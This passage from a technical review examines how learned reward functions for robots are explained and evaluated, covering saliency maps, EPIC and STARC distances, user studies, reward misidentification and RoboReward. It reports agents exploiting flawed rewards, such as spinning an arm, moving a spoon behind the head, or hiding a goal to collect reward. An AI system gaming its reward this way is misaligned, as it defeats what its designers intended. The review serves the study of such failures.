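Training a policy on the reward and watching the robot would also expose some faults. Jenner and Gleave (2022), in *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, object that this takes a lot of computation in complex environments, and that bad behavior may come from either the reward or the training. Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020), in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, add that an objective is often simpler than the means of achieving it. They borrow an example from Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which a visitor to an unfamiliar city can't predict a friend's turns on the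 drive to the airport but can predict where the drive will end. However, the example concerns the friend's actual objective, and a learned reward can be much more complicated than the objective behind it.

| Method | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient saliency | One situation | How strongly the reward responds to a tiny change in each input |
| Occlusion | One image | How much the reward changes when a blur covers each region |
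| Counterfactual inputs | Situations that an engineer has altered by hand | The reward for each altered situation |
| Rewriting | The whole reward function | A simpler reward with the same optimal policies |
| Imitation by a decision tree | Many situations and their rewards | A tree that roughly reproduces the rewards |
| Counterfactual trajectories | Part of a robot's trajectory | An alternative from the same starting point, with the average reward of both |

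### Which inputs does the reward use?

For the four-feature coffee reward, gradient saliency would return the four weights, because the derivative of a weighted sum with respect to a feature is that feature's weight. In a neural network, the derivatives change between situations. Suppose a network's reward rises with distance from the laptop up to 30 cm and then levels off. The saliency map shows a strong response to distance when the mug is 20 cm away but none when it is 50 cm away, so the second map alone could suggest that the laptop doesn't affect the reward. The maps that Michaud and colleagues plot also show only the size of each derivative, not its sign, so a laptop that appears bright on the map could mean that the robot gains reward by avoiding it or by approaching it.

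Occlusion suits camera images better than changing one pixel value at a time. The networks that Michaud and colleagues trained on Atari games take four greyscale frames of 84 × 84 pixels, or 28,224 numbers, and a small change in any one of them hardly matters. Occlusion blurs one patch at a time, which removes information about exactly where an object is, and maps how much the reward changes. Counterfactual inputs take more work because an engineer has to invent them, but they can test a specific hypothesis about the reward. Michaud and colleagues therefore use the occlusion maps to form hypotheses and counterfactual inputs to test them. They also tried several more elaborate methods, including Shapley values, which performed poorly on these rewards.

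Michaud and colleagues trained each network to predict the true reward directly, using transitions from an expert policy, rather than learning the reward by IRL. This should produce a better reward than IRL can infer from human behaviour, yet they still found serious faults.

In one experiment, an agent on an 11 × 11 grid had to reach a goal square in either the top left or the bottom right corner. The true reward was 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise. The environment computes this reward by finding the goal in the image before a move and checking whether the agent covers it in the image after the move. But the saliency maps showed that the learned reward depended almost entirely on the second image. Michaud and colleagues guessed that the network had learned to give 1 to any image without a visible goal, which fits the training data because the agent hides the goal when it stands on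 it.

Tests on invented images confirmed this. When the goal was erased, the reward was close to 1 even though the agent had reached nothing. When a second goal was added, the reward for reaching one of the two was close to 0, and with many goals it was negative. A camera-based reward for putting a mug on a coaster could have a similar fault. If the network had learned to treat a hidden coaster as success, the robot could get the full reward by blocking the camera's view of the coaster with its gripper.

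In the Atari game Breakout, the occlusion maps highlighted the ball, which makes sense because the player scores when the ball hits a brick. In Seaquest, they highlighted the score display, which changes at the same moment as the reward, so the network only had to detect that the digits had changed. In Breakout, the display changes one step later, too late for the network to use it.

### Why can the output change without changing the behaviour?

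These shortcuts depend on details of the training environment, but a reward that uses them can still train a good policy when those details change. Michaud and colleagues tested the grid reward in an environment with a goal in both corners. As the saliency maps suggested, its outputs changed a lot, to about 0 on a goal and slightly below 0 elsewhere, instead of 1 and 0. A policy trained on this reward still did almost exactly as well as one trained on the true reward, because reaching a goal earned more than not reaching one.

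A robot's behaviour depends on how rewards compare with each other, while saliency methods measure how much the reward changes. In the first mug example, a point near the laptop had a reward of 0.70 and a point near the person had 0.65. Multiplying both by 10 changes the outputs a lot, but the robot still takes the mug past the laptop. If we instead subtract 0.06 from the first reward, the outputs barely change, but the robot takes the mug past the person. A method that treats all changes in output alike will flag the multiplication, which doesn't affect the robot's behaviour, and may well miss the subtraction, which does.

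The grid reward also worked by luck. Michaud and colleagues imagine adding an object that removes all the goals when the agent reaches it. The learned reward would lead the agent straight to this object, and the agent would earn nothing under the true reward.

In the Atari games, they hid the score display and trained new policies for 10 million steps. The table shows how many points the policies earned.

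| Game | Score display | Policy trained on true reward | Policy trained on learned reward | Learned as share of true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | Shown | 360 | 142 | 39% |
| Breakout | Hidden | 259 | 90 | 35% |
| Seaquest | Shown | 1,746 | 712 | 41% |
| Seaquest | Hidden | 934 | 540 | 58% |

The occlusion maps correctly predicted how hiding the score would change the learned rewards' outputs, but not which policy would suffer more. Hiding the score left the Breakout reward unaffected and made the Seaquest reward much noisier, yet the policy trained on the learned reward lost 37% of its points in Breakout and only 24% in Seaquest. These losses don't measure damage to the learned reward alone, because policies trained on the true reward also did worse with the score hidden. Relative to the true-reward policy, however, the policy trained on the learned Seaquest reward did better with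 the score hidden than with it visible, even though the score was that reward's most important input.

### Can a reward be rewritten more simply?

Jenner and Gleave remove some of the irrelevant differences before anyone looks at the reward. They add potential-based shaping to the learned reward and search for the potential that makes the result easiest to read. One measure of readability is the average absolute value of the reward, which is low when the reward is zero almost everywhere. Another is the average absolute difference between consecutive rewards, which is low when the reward changes smoothly. No single measure captures everything that makes a reward readable, so they suggest rewriting the reward in several ways and letting the user choose. The method works on any network because it needs only the reward's outputs.

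The rewriting would fully cancel the strange shaped reward described earlier, which added 4.5 when the mug moved over the laptop, subtracted 0.5 for each further step there and subtracted 5 when the mug moved away. A new potential of −5 above the laptop and 0 elsewhere adds −4.5, +0.5 and +5 to these amounts, so they all become zero and the puzzling bonus disappears from the heat map. The rewriting can't remove a real preference, because shaping never changes which policies are optimal.

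Jenner and Gleave first tested the method on hand-written rewards in a 10 × 10 grid. The simplest reward was 1 for reaching one square and 0 everywhere else. They disguised it with three kinds of shaping, one of them random, and each time the method recovered a reward close to the original.

The method helped much less with learned rewards. Jenner and Gleave trained some rewards with AIRL on an expert policy's trajectories and others on simulated preferences. Even after rewriting, the rewards learned from preferences looked very noisy, although the goal was somewhat easier to see. The AIRL rewards differed even more from the true reward, and shaping couldn't remove the difference. This weakens the argument that rewards are easier to understand than policies, because the true objective can be stated in a short sentence, yet the reward that IRL recovered from the behaviour was hard to read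 even for people who knew that objective.

If the AIRL rewards had been shaped versions of the true reward, rewriting should have uncovered the true reward, as it did with the hand-written examples. It didn't, and Jenner and Gleave conclude that valid shaping alone doesn't explain why the AIRL rewards remained messy.

They also tested the method on mountain car, in which a car has to build momentum to get out of a valley. They couldn't show every possible transition, so they plotted the reward over time along expert trajectories. Rewriting made the curves of the learned rewards much simpler, especially when the simulated person had rewarded progress as well as success. But these plots cover only situations that the expert visits, and a robot that exploits a fault in the reward may go elsewhere.

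A rewritten reward may also not be the one the robot trained on, and one of the two may be much easier to learn from than the other. Allowing more kinds of rewrites, such as moving reward between the possible outcomes of an action, could simplify the reward further, but the simpler version could then mislead readers about what the robot will do with a new gripper.

### Replacing the reward with a decision tree

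A cruder way to simplify a reward is to train a decision tree to imitate it, as Jacob Russell and Eugene Santos did in *Explaining Reward Functions in Markov Decision Processes* (2019). According to Michaud and colleagues, Russell and Santos then ranked the features by their importance across all states and in individual states. For individual states they used LIME, which fits a simple model around a single input. They argued that people can trust the explanation if the two rankings largely agree.

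Unlike a reward rewritten with shaping, the tree usually isn't equivalent to the original reward, and Michaud and colleagues object that it may not reproduce the original's faults. A fault that is rare in the data can still dominate the robot's behaviour. Suppose a network wrongly gives a bonus of 1 for an odd posture that appears in 0.1% of the sampled states. Ignoring the bonus adds only 0.001 to the tree's mean squared error, so a small tree will probably leave it out, and the two rankings of features could still agree. But a robot that maximises the original reward could learn to adopt that posture and hold it.

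### Comparing a trajectory with an alternative

*Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (Wehner, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert, 2024) explains a reward by showing what would have earned more or less. Each explanation pairs part of the robot's trajectory with an alternative that starts in the same state, and gives the average reward per step for both. In the paper's illustration, a car that drives straight gets +4, while one that swerves gets +2. A user might conclude that the reward penalises swerving or getting close to the other lane.

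There are many possible alternatives, so Wehner and colleagues score them on six criteria. A good alternative:

- gets a very different reward from the original
- otherwise resembles the original
- differs from the examples the user has already seen
- starts in a state where the robot's policy strongly favours some actions
- earns a high reward, so that the robot might plausibly do it
- is short.

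One algorithm searches a tree of possible actions for the alternative with the highest weighted score. A simpler algorithm makes the robot deviate from its trajectory for three steps and then follow its usual policy.

Wehner and colleagues tested these explanations on an AIRL reward for a grid representing a burning building. The agent has 75 steps to rescue seven people, worth 10 points each, and to use a fire extinguisher, worth 1 point per step. In place of human readers, they trained a neural network on 800 explanations. The network learned to predict the average reward from 46 hand-written features of each trajectory, such as how many people the agent had saved.

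The correlation between the network's predictions for new trajectories and the actual rewards never exceeded 0.60, so a linear fit to the predictions would explain at most 36% of the variation in reward. The network learned most from the tree search, less from the simpler algorithm, and least from random alternatives. Wehner and colleagues suggest that it may have had too few examples, or that the features left out important information. They also report that the AIRL reward was noisy and often gave different values to apparently similar situations, which is consistent with what Jenner and Gleave found.

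Shaping can make these comparisons misleading. The trajectories from the tree search were about three steps long on average. Suppose the robot keeps the mug away from the laptop for three steps, while the alternative moves it over the laptop on the third. Under the strange shaped reward, the alternative gets 4.5 more in total, or 1.5 more per step, so the reward appears to favor holding coffee above the laptop. The comparison ends before later penalties cancel the bonus. Rewriting the reward before generating the alternatives might prevent this mistake.

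A neural network is also a questionable substitute for a person. Giving more weight to short trajectories barely helped the network, but Wehner and colleagues note that people can take in only a few differences at once. They acknowledge that their experiments don't show whether the explanations help people, and call for a user study.

### What do people learn from an explanation?

User studies have mostly looked at linear rewards, whose weights are already readable. In *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration*, Sanneman and Shah (2021) planned an experiment to compare two ways of explaining a reward. The first describes the features and weights, either in full, as a selection of the most important ones, or as abstractions that combine several features. The second shows behaviour, such as the best and worst trajectories or what the robot does in the states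 where a wrong action would reduce its reward most. They expected descriptions to work better for simple problems and behaviour for complex ones.

*An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* (2022) reports that when a reward had more features, participants understood it less well and found the task more demanding. Direct information about the reward worked well at every level of complexity, so the study gives little support to the idea that showing behaviour is better for complex rewards. However, full or nearly full information made more work for participants. Abstractions led to better understanding than any other approach except direct information. For complex rewards, they were also associated with less work and better ratings.

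In *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI*, Sanneman, Tucker and Shah (2023) then tested which abstractions work best. In one task, participants had to find the best path across a 5 × 5 grid in which each square had a reward between −1 and 1. They saw a heat map that divided the grid into one to eight regions. In another task, they collected coloured samples, and the heat map grouped the colours by value.

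The complexity of such a map is how much information its regions contain about the exact squares, and its distortion is the mean squared error when someone predicts each square's reward from its region. Suppose four squares have rewards of 1, 0.8, −0.8 and −1. A map that groups the first two and the last two has a distortion of 0.01, because each reward is 0.1 away from its region's average. A map that groups the first with the last and the second with the third has a distortion of 0.82, because both regions have an average of 0. The two maps are equally complex, but knowing a square's region in the second map doesn't help someone predict its reward.

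To generate good maps, Sanneman and colleagues chose regions that maximise

I(Y; Z) − β I(X; Z),

where I(Y; Z) is the number of bits that the region Z reveals about the reward Y, and I(X; Z) is the number of bits it reveals about the exact features X. Raising β gives simpler maps. They also made misleading maps by grouping squares according to something irrelevant, such as their horizontal position.

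After seeing a map, participants ranked features by importance. The score is the number of pairwise comparisons shared by the participant's ranking and the correct one, divided by the number of distinct comparisons across both. If the correct order is laptop, uprightness, person, and a participant answers uprightness, laptop, person, the rankings share two of four distinct comparisons, so the score is 0.5.

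Participants also gave what they thought was the best path. The score for this is

1 − (R_best − R_participant) / (R_best − R_worst),

where each R is a path's total reward. If the best path earns 3, the worst −1 and the participant's path 2, the score is 0.75. Participants then rated their workload on NASA's Task Load Index, a standard questionnaire with six questions.

Fifty-one people completed the grid task and 47 completed the colour task. After exclusions, 45 remained in each. The table shows rank correlations, which are −1 when one quantity always falls as the other rises.

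| Task and reward | Distortion and feature ranking | Distortion and best path | Complexity and workload |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, smoothly changing reward | −0.97 | −0.63 | 0.23 (not significant) |
| Grid, random reward | −0.83 | −0.68 | 0.53 |
| Colours, smoothly changing reward | −0.47 | Not significant | 0.24 (not significant) |
| Colours, reward with jumps | −0.40 | Not significant | 0.18 (not significant) |

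When the researchers combined the two rewards in each task and allowed for differences between participants, more complex maps did increase workload significantly in both tasks. More accurate maps consistently helped people rank the features, but they helped people find a good path only in the grid task, where the heat map covered the same squares that participants had to cross. In the colour task, participants had to look up the colours in one picture and plan a path in another. Some also found the best path by chance. Reading a robot arm's weights is even harder, because the reader has to work out from a list of numbers how seven joints will move.

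Other work also suggests that understanding the weights and predicting the behaviour are different skills. In her thesis, *Transparent Value Alignment*, Sanneman (2023) analysed four measures of how closely a person's reward matches a robot's. She found two components, one for features and weights and the other for behaviour. She also stresses that abstractions have to suit the task and the user.

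A poor abstraction could hide the fault an engineer needs to find. Suppose a learned reward has a weight of 0.7 on distance to the laptop and zero on distance to the person. An explanation might combine the two into "distance from obstacles", with a weight of 0.35 on their sum. If the distances vary independently and by the same amount, this summary misses half of the variation in their contribution to the reward, so its distortion would be high. But if the person stands beside the laptop in every recorded scene, the two distances are always the same and the distortion is zero, even though the summary hides that the robot ignores people.

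### Robots that explain themselves by example

A robot can also show people a few trajectories and let them infer its objective, as an IRL algorithm would. Sanneman and Shah describe a 2019 experiment by Huang and colleagues, who chose the examples by modelling how a person would learn from them. One version of the model assumed that people infer the objective exactly, and the other that they infer it approximately. Participants then had to identify the robot's best trajectory, which tests whether they can predict its behaviour but not whether they know the reward weights. Huang and colleagues also assumed that participants already knew which features the robot's objective depended on.

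The examples a robot uses to show its learned reward can be as ambiguous as a person's demonstrations. If the robot shows only a choice between paths A and B, viewers can't tell whether its reward favors longer or shorter paths, so it should also show a choice between A and E. Viewers who don't know that length is a feature may still misread the choice.

When a robot learns by asking people to compare trajectories, a question that tells it a lot may look arbitrary to the person answering. *Here's What I've Learned* (2022) therefore looks for questions that also show the person what the robot has learned. For example, a robot that had learned to avoid a laptop but was still unsure about height could ask about two paths that both avoid the laptop, one high and one low. The person would then see both what the robot had learned and what it still needed to know.

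### Does trust follow the quality of the reward?

Being able to rank the features correctly or predict where the mug will go is neither necessary nor sufficient for trusting the robot. To find out whether explanations help people trust the right robots, researchers would have to show people both good and bad rewards and measure their trust in each.

The 2023 experiment by Sanneman and colleagues was not designed to test whether people trust a good reward more than a bad one. It scored participants' paths by the same reward that the heat maps described, so the reward itself could never be wrong, even if a map was inaccurate. Participants' ratings of the explanations can't show this either. In the 2022 experiments, abstractions improved ratings in the same complex settings where they reduced workload, so people may have preferred explanations that were easier to use. Michaud and colleagues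 warn that their methods could give engineers a false sense of security, because the methods sometimes reveal faults but can't guarantee that none remain.

*Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) tests whether people can judge if their feedback improved an agent, which is closer to the decision a robot's user has to make. Participants gave feedback to an agent in a grid world and then compared its original policy with the updated one, so they judged policies rather than rewards. The study compared four ways of presenting the update, including one without any demonstration.

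People can also check a reward without understanding its weights. In *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025) propose measuring how well a reward function matches a person's preferences. For the coffee task, someone could rank a few recorded trajectories and compare their ranking with the reward's. Any disagreement would point to a specific pair of trajectories to investigate. However, a robot that optimises the reward may produce trajectories unlike any that the person ranked.

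## Do learned rewards match the intended ones when a robot optimises them?

How well a learned reward appears to match the intended one depends on the situations in which researchers compare them, because a robot that optimises a reward may do things nobody has recorded.

### Measuring the match

The easiest measure is accuracy on held-out comparisons. Researchers keep some pairs of trajectories out of training and count how often the learned reward scores the preferred trajectory higher. The preferences come from a person or from a formula used in place of one. This test requires no robot, but it covers only the kinds of trajectories in the test set.

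When a robot optimises a learned reward, its regret is how much less intended reward its policy earns than the best possible policy would. If the best way of carrying the mug earns 3 and the robot's way earns 2, the regret is 1. To calculate regret, researchers need a formula for the intended reward and must train a policy on each learned reward they want to test.

High regret can also mean that the training algorithm optimised a good reward poorly. Researchers can check this by using the learned reward to score both the robot's policy and the policy that is best under the intended reward. If the robot's policy scores higher, the learned reward is at fault, because even perfect training on it would not have produced the best policy.

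A third approach compares the reward functions directly, without training a policy. Subtracting one from the other doesn't work, because doubling a reward or adding shaping changes its values but not the best behaviour.

### EPIC, DARD and STARC

EPIC, short for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison, removes these harmless differences first. Gleave and colleagues introduced it in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020). The user begins by choosing a coverage distribution, which states how often each possible move counts in the comparison. A move consists of a state s, an action a and the next state s′. EPIC then removes any shaping from each reward R by calculating

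C(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)],

where E is the average over random states S and S′ and a random action A. The three added terms are the average reward for leaving s′, for leaving s, and for a move between two random states. Finally, EPIC calculates the correlation ρ between the two transformed rewards over the chosen moves and converts it into a distance:

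D = √((1 − ρ) / 2).

The distance is 0 if the rewards are perfectly correlated, about 0.71 if they are uncorrelated and 1 if they are exact opposites. Multiplying a reward by a positive number or adding a constant to it does not change the distance.

The strange shaped reward from the coffee task illustrates the second step. With γ = 0.9, its shaping adds 4.5 for moving the mug over the laptop, −0.5 for keeping it there, −5 for moving it away and 0 for keeping it elsewhere. Suppose that half of the random states are above the laptop. The shaping then adds an average of −2.75 for steps that start above the laptop, 2.25 for steps that start elsewhere and −0.25 overall. For the move over the laptop, the formula gives 4.5 + 0.9 × (−2.75) − 2.25 − 0.9 × (−0.25) = 0. The other three amounts also become zero, so only the real preferences remain.

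Many of these random moves are impossible, such as a mug that jumps across the table in one step. A neural network has no training data for such moves, so its outputs for them are arbitrary and can distort the distance. DARD, which Wulfe and colleagues proposed in 2022, uses an approximate model of the environment to average over more plausible moves.

Skalse, Farnik and colleagues (2023) object in *STARC* that EPIC can assign a distance above zero to rewards that are equivalent in the robot's actual environment. In the earlier example of a push that succeeds half the time, swapping the rewards for success and failure leaves the average at 2, so every policy earns the same under both versions. EPIC still gives the two versions a distance above zero because it compares each outcome separately. STARC distances are zero in this case because they first average over the outcomes of each action,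 using the true probabilities. They also bound the worst-case regret from above and below, so a small distance guarantees low regret.

However, a STARC distance applies to one environment, and computing it requires that environment's transition probabilities. The two versions of the push reward lead to different behaviour with a better gripper, but the distance of zero between them would not reflect this.

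EPIC's weakness in practice is that its result depends on the coverage distribution the user chooses. Two rewards can agree almost perfectly on recorded trajectories but disagree in the states that a robot reaches later, so the measured distance between them can be small or large.

### Accurate rewards that train bad policies

*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022; final version 2023) tests whether accurate rewards lead to good policies, using rewards learned from preferences between trajectories rather than from demonstrations.

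They used three simulated tasks, in which a two-joint arm had to reach a target, an assistive arm had to feed a person with a spoon, and another had to scratch an itch on a person's arm. For each task, they trained an expert policy on a known reward and replaced between none and all of its actions with random ones. This gave 324 trajectories of varying quality. They then used the known reward to identify the better trajectory in every possible pair, which made 52,326 comparisons. They trained a small neural network on these comparisons to learn a reward, then trained a new policy on that reward for a million steps.

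| Task | Accuracy on test comparisons | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward | Learned reward earned by the two policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10% | 83% | 45 and 3 |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60% | 99% | 277 and 124 |
| Itch scratching | 92.8% | 1% | 97% | 17 and 10 |

In the last column, the policy trained on the learned reward comes first. In all three tasks, this policy scored higher on the learned reward than the much better policy did, so the fault lay in the reward. Tien and colleagues call this reward misidentification, where a learned reward predicts held-out data well but leads to bad behaviour when a robot optimises it.

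More data only partly solved the problem. When the number of comparisons increased from 780 to 52,326, success at feeding rose from 6% to 60%, but success at reaching rose only from 4% to 10%, and itch scratching stayed near zero. However, the rewards learned from the two larger datasets were roughly right for a simulated running robot. Its true reward depends almost entirely on forward speed, which the network received as an input.

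In the feeding task, the learned reward predicted the comparisons accurately but differed from the true reward. If d is the spoon's position in metres relative to the mouth, negative in front of the face and positive behind it, then part of the true reward is −|d|, which is highest at the mouth. In most recorded trajectories the spoon approached from the front, where −|d| equals d, so a reward that uses d itself fits the comparisons almost as well. At 20 cm in front of the mouth, both rewards give −0.2, and at the mouth both give 0. At 20 cm behind the mouth, the true reward gives −0.2, but the learned reward gives +0.2. The robot therefore moved the spoon towards the head and even behind it.

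An engineer could easily spot this mistake in a written formula. In the network, gradient saliency showed it, because the reward's gradient with respect to d stayed positive behind the head instead of changing sign. But to recognise this as a mistake, an engineer had to know that the spoon should stop at the mouth, and think to check positions that the recordings hardly covered.

### Distractors, hidden food and wrong labels

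In the reaching task, the true reward depends only on distance to the target and motor effort. The network also received the joint angles and speeds. Higher speed happened to coincide with slightly higher reward in the recordings, so the network gave speed a small positive effect. The arm can turn much faster than it did in most recordings, and the policy exploited this by folding the arm and spinning it.

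Removing such distractor features greatly improved the reaching policy, and performance fell almost in proportion to the number left in. Someone has to know which features to remove, but a later method, Masked IRL, uses language to help with that. Removing distractors did not help with feeding, because the main error there involved the spoon's position, which the true reward does depend on.

Hiding a relevant feature can also prevent a robot from learning a good reward, even when the robot has enough information to perform the task well. In a separate set of feeding runs, the policy trained on a learned reward succeeded 97% of the time when the reward network received information about the food, but only 4% of the time when it didn't. In the second case, the robot brought the spoon close to the mouth but spilled the food on the way. A policy trained on the true reward, also without observing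 the food, succeeded 99% of the time because the simulator still rewarded it for food that reached the mouth.

The itch-scratching network's inputs contained all the information it needed, but the network had to combine them to recognise a good scratch, which requires touching the right area, moving far enough from the previous point of contact and not pressing too hard. More data, a larger network and the removal of distractors did not solve the problem. Performance rose sharply when Tien and colleagues added an input that directly indicated whether the robot had scratched. The finding favours hand-designed features, which many neural-network methods in this field aim to replace.

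Wrong labels made the policies worse but barely changed test accuracy. One simulated person chose between trajectories by the exponential rule instead of always picking the better one. This mislabelled just under 3% of the pairs in the experiments for which the paper gives the error rate. Rewards with 99.5% validation accuracy led to worse policies than rewards with 98.5% that were learned from less data, so selecting the reward with the highest accuracy would not have produced the best policy.

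### When the distance between rewards reverses

EPIC compares the reward functions directly, but that may not solve this problem. Tien and colleagues calculated EPIC twice for each learned reward, first on the states from the reward's training data and then on the states the robot visited while optimising the reward.

| Learned reward | Distance from true reward on training data | Distance on states visited during optimisation |
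|---|---|---|
| Feeding, correct labels | 0.165 | 0.130 |
| Feeding, noisy labels | 0.136 | 0.164 |
| Smaller network | 0.233 | 0.598 |
| Larger network | 0.210 | 0.707 |
| Feeding, food observed | 0.165 | 0.309 |
| Feeding, food hidden | 0.684 | 0.699 |

On the training data, noisy labels appear to give a better reward than correct ones, and the larger network appears better than the smaller one. Both rankings reverse on the states that the robot visited when it used the learned rewards. The larger network's reward had a correlation of about 0.91 with the true reward on the training data, but on the visited states its distance from the true reward was 0.707, which corresponds to a correlation of zero.

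The hidden-food case is the exception. Its learned reward was far from the true one even on the training data, so EPIC would have exposed the fault before anyone trained a policy. This makes sense because the missing information affected ordinary trajectories as well as unusual ones.

In the other two comparisons, the second column of distances is the informative one. Researchers can calculate those distances only after training a policy on the reward, and by then they could measure the regret instead.

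The researchers also estimated how far each policy had moved from the reward's training data. The divergence was about 46 when the food was hidden from the network, compared with 5 when the network observed it. In the reaching task with the largest dataset, however, the divergence was slightly lower with noisy labels than with correct ones. A small shift therefore doesn't show that a reward is right, although a large one is a reason to distrust it.

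### Why low error does not guarantee low regret

Fluri, Lang and colleagues explain these failures mathematically in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (2024). They prove that if a learned reward's average error on the data is low enough, optimising it guarantees low regret. But for any fixed error level, there are realistic data distributions under which a reward with that error can lead to a policy with high regret.

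The earlier example of a mistaken bonus for an odd posture shows how a learned reward can have low error on the data but still lead to high regret. The bonus adds only 0.001 to the average error on the data, but if the robot learns to hold the posture, the average error over the states it visits is 1. Optimisation makes this likely because it steers the robot towards states where the learned reward is too high.

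If the rarest state makes up a share m of the data, an average error of ε guarantees an error of at most ε/m in any single state. For the arm with ten million configurations, m can be at most one ten-millionth, so guaranteeing an error below 0.1 in every configuration would require an average error below 0.00000001. No laboratory could rely on this guarantee for a flexible reward. A reward with four weights needs much less data because an observation in one state also constrains the reward in all the others, but this constraint no longer protects against errors if the four features are the wrong ones.

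One possible remedy is to penalise the robot for departing from familiar states or behaviour. Fluri and colleagues show that similar problems persist when the penalty is for departing from a reference policy. Tien and colleagues tried a penalty based on a classifier trained to distinguish the reward's training data from the states the robot visited during optimisation. This made the policies worse, apparently because the robot could now exploit the classifier's mistakes as well as the reward's. Tien and colleagues still think other penalties of this kind might work.

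### What carries over to demonstrations

The exponential rule for choosing between two trajectories is the same as maximum entropy IRL with two paths, so a reward learned from demonstrations has many of the same problems as one learned from comparisons. If everyone demonstrates feeding from the front, d and −|d| fit the demonstrations equally well. If the network can't observe the food, it can't learn from demonstrations that the food matters.

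Demonstrations may even cover fewer situations than the comparisons did, because people usually show only good behaviour. The comparisons included random flailing, so the network at least learned that flailing was bad. The results for wrong labels apply less directly to demonstrations, which have no labels. A teacher's habits cause a different kind of error.

Unlike learning from a fixed set of comparisons, IRL also keeps checking the robot's current behaviour against the demonstrations, so it can use the robot's mistakes to correct the reward that caused them. Suppose adversarial IRL starts to reward moving the spoon behind the head, and the robot does this in half its attempts. No demonstrator does this, so the discriminator soon learns that these states come from the robot, and training lowers their reward.

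This protection covers only the mistakes that the robot makes during training. A different policy, or the same one in a new scene, might make others. Guided cost learning keeps earlier attempts, but an algorithm that trains only on recent ones could gradually lose a correction after the robot stops making the mistake. This may partly explain why Finn and colleagues' almond-pouring reward worked much better for the policy trained alongside it than for a new one. They did not test this explanation.

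Retraining also can't supply missing information. If the discriminator's inputs don't include the food, it can't distinguish two attempts that differ only in whether the food stays on the spoon.

Tien and colleagues tested a form of retraining for rewards learned from preferences. In each round, they sampled ten trajectories from the latest policy, added correct preference labels comparing them with each other and with the existing trajectories, and briefly updated both the reward and the policy. After 50 rounds, the reward's test error was very low, but the policies still performed poorly. The team calls this a preliminary exploration, and a longer or better-designed process might do more. Even so, the result shows that adding the robot's own attempts to the data is not a reliable fix on its own.

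### Confusion in fixed datasets

Robots can't always collect new attempts, because this takes time and can be dangerous. Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024), in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, study the case where the set of recorded trajectories is fixed. They built six small grid worlds in which an irrelevant feature correlates with success.

In three of the tasks, the agent carries a glass of water to a goal. The water ripples while the agent moves and calms when it stops. In recordings where the agent goes straight to the goal and stays there, calm water predicts success. A learned reward function that gives calm water a high score will therefore reward the agent for stopping anywhere. Robot arms also tend to stop moving when they finish a task, so a reward function learned from videos of successful attempts could have the same flaw.

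In the other three, the correlation no longer holds when the setting changes. For example, during training, most of the keys the agent should pick up are yellow, while most of the distracting objects are not. Later, both can be any colour.

The proposed remedy, IMPEC, keeps the trajectories in a single ranked list. At each step, it adds the trajectory whose ranking it estimates would most reduce uncertainty about the reward. The person compares the new trajectory with a few others until its place in the list is clear, which also determines how it compares with the rest. With 16 trajectories already ranked, four or five answers can provide 16 comparisons.

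In the version with water and a row of lava, IMPEC raised the average return from 8.7 to 17.7 and reduced the standard deviation over five training runs from 12.8 to 2.0. With ordinary preference learning, some runs found the right goal and others found the spurious one on the same task, so a single successful run is weak evidence that a method learns the right reward.

The evidence for IMPEC is modest. Every method did badly on another task, finding the right door, and Chen and colleagues say the statistical evidence for their improvements is not particularly strong. A ranked list can also spread errors, because one wrong answer may misplace a trajectory relative to many others. None of the tasks involves a robot arm.

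### RoboReward

The largest robot reward models of 2026 learn from many robots and tasks, which is meant to avoid these problems. They start from vision-language models (neural networks trained on images and text) and score a video of a robot against a written instruction. Like XIRL and SARM, they mostly measure task progress.

*RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) trains models that score a whole attempt from 1 (no success) to 5 (perfect completion). Most public robot datasets contain almost only successful demonstrations, so the researchers create failures by changing a video's instruction or by cutting the video short before the task is finished. For example, a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot becomes a failure when the instruction is changed to cleaning the pot. Another dataset adds real failures that people have scored.

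Without these artificial failures, the average error of the smaller RoboReward model rose from 0.85 to 1.45 points on the five-point scale. Its error hardly changed on the dataset of real failures from a single type of robot, so testing on that robot alone would have missed the problem.

Lee and colleagues compared 22 models on 2,831 attempts whose scores people had checked. The larger RoboReward model had the lowest average error, 0.67, just ahead of GPT-5 mini with 0.69. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, which Google developed for robotics, had an error of 0.91. These general-purpose models date from 2025, so newer ones may do better. Accuracy also varied widely between robots. The larger RoboReward model had an error of 1.39 on videos of two arms handling a towel.

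The same average error can come from harmless mistakes or dangerous ones. An average error of 0.67 could mean that two in three scores are off by one point, or that one in six is off by four points, with complete failures scored as perfect successes. A robot could learn a lot from the first reward but would probably exploit the second.

The researchers therefore also trained policies. They started with a general policy that rarely succeeded on a six-joint arm, then improved it using one of three rewards. Each result comes from 20 trials.

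| Reward | Move a toy onto a towel | Open a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward, larger model | 50% | 80% |
| Person judging success | 75% | 90% |

In simulation, Lee and colleagues also found a correlation of 0.83 between a reward model's accuracy on held-out attempts and the success of the policy trained with that model. They conclude that held-out accuracy is a useful guide to performance, which seems to contradict the results for feeding and reaching.

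The two findings may both be right, because the experiments differed in two ways. First, the simulated RoboReward models ranged from untrained to fully trained, and over such a wide range, better models are almost certain to train better policies. The feeding and reaching rewards were all accurate, and the remaining differences in accuracy predicted little. Second, the RoboReward experiments started from policies that had already learned from demonstrations, and the training method, DSRL, adjusts the random noise from which such a policy generates its actions. This made the robot less likely to discover something as odd as spinning its arm. If this explanation is right, held-out accuracy can rule out bad reward models but can't show that a good one is safe to optimise freely.

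### Robometer

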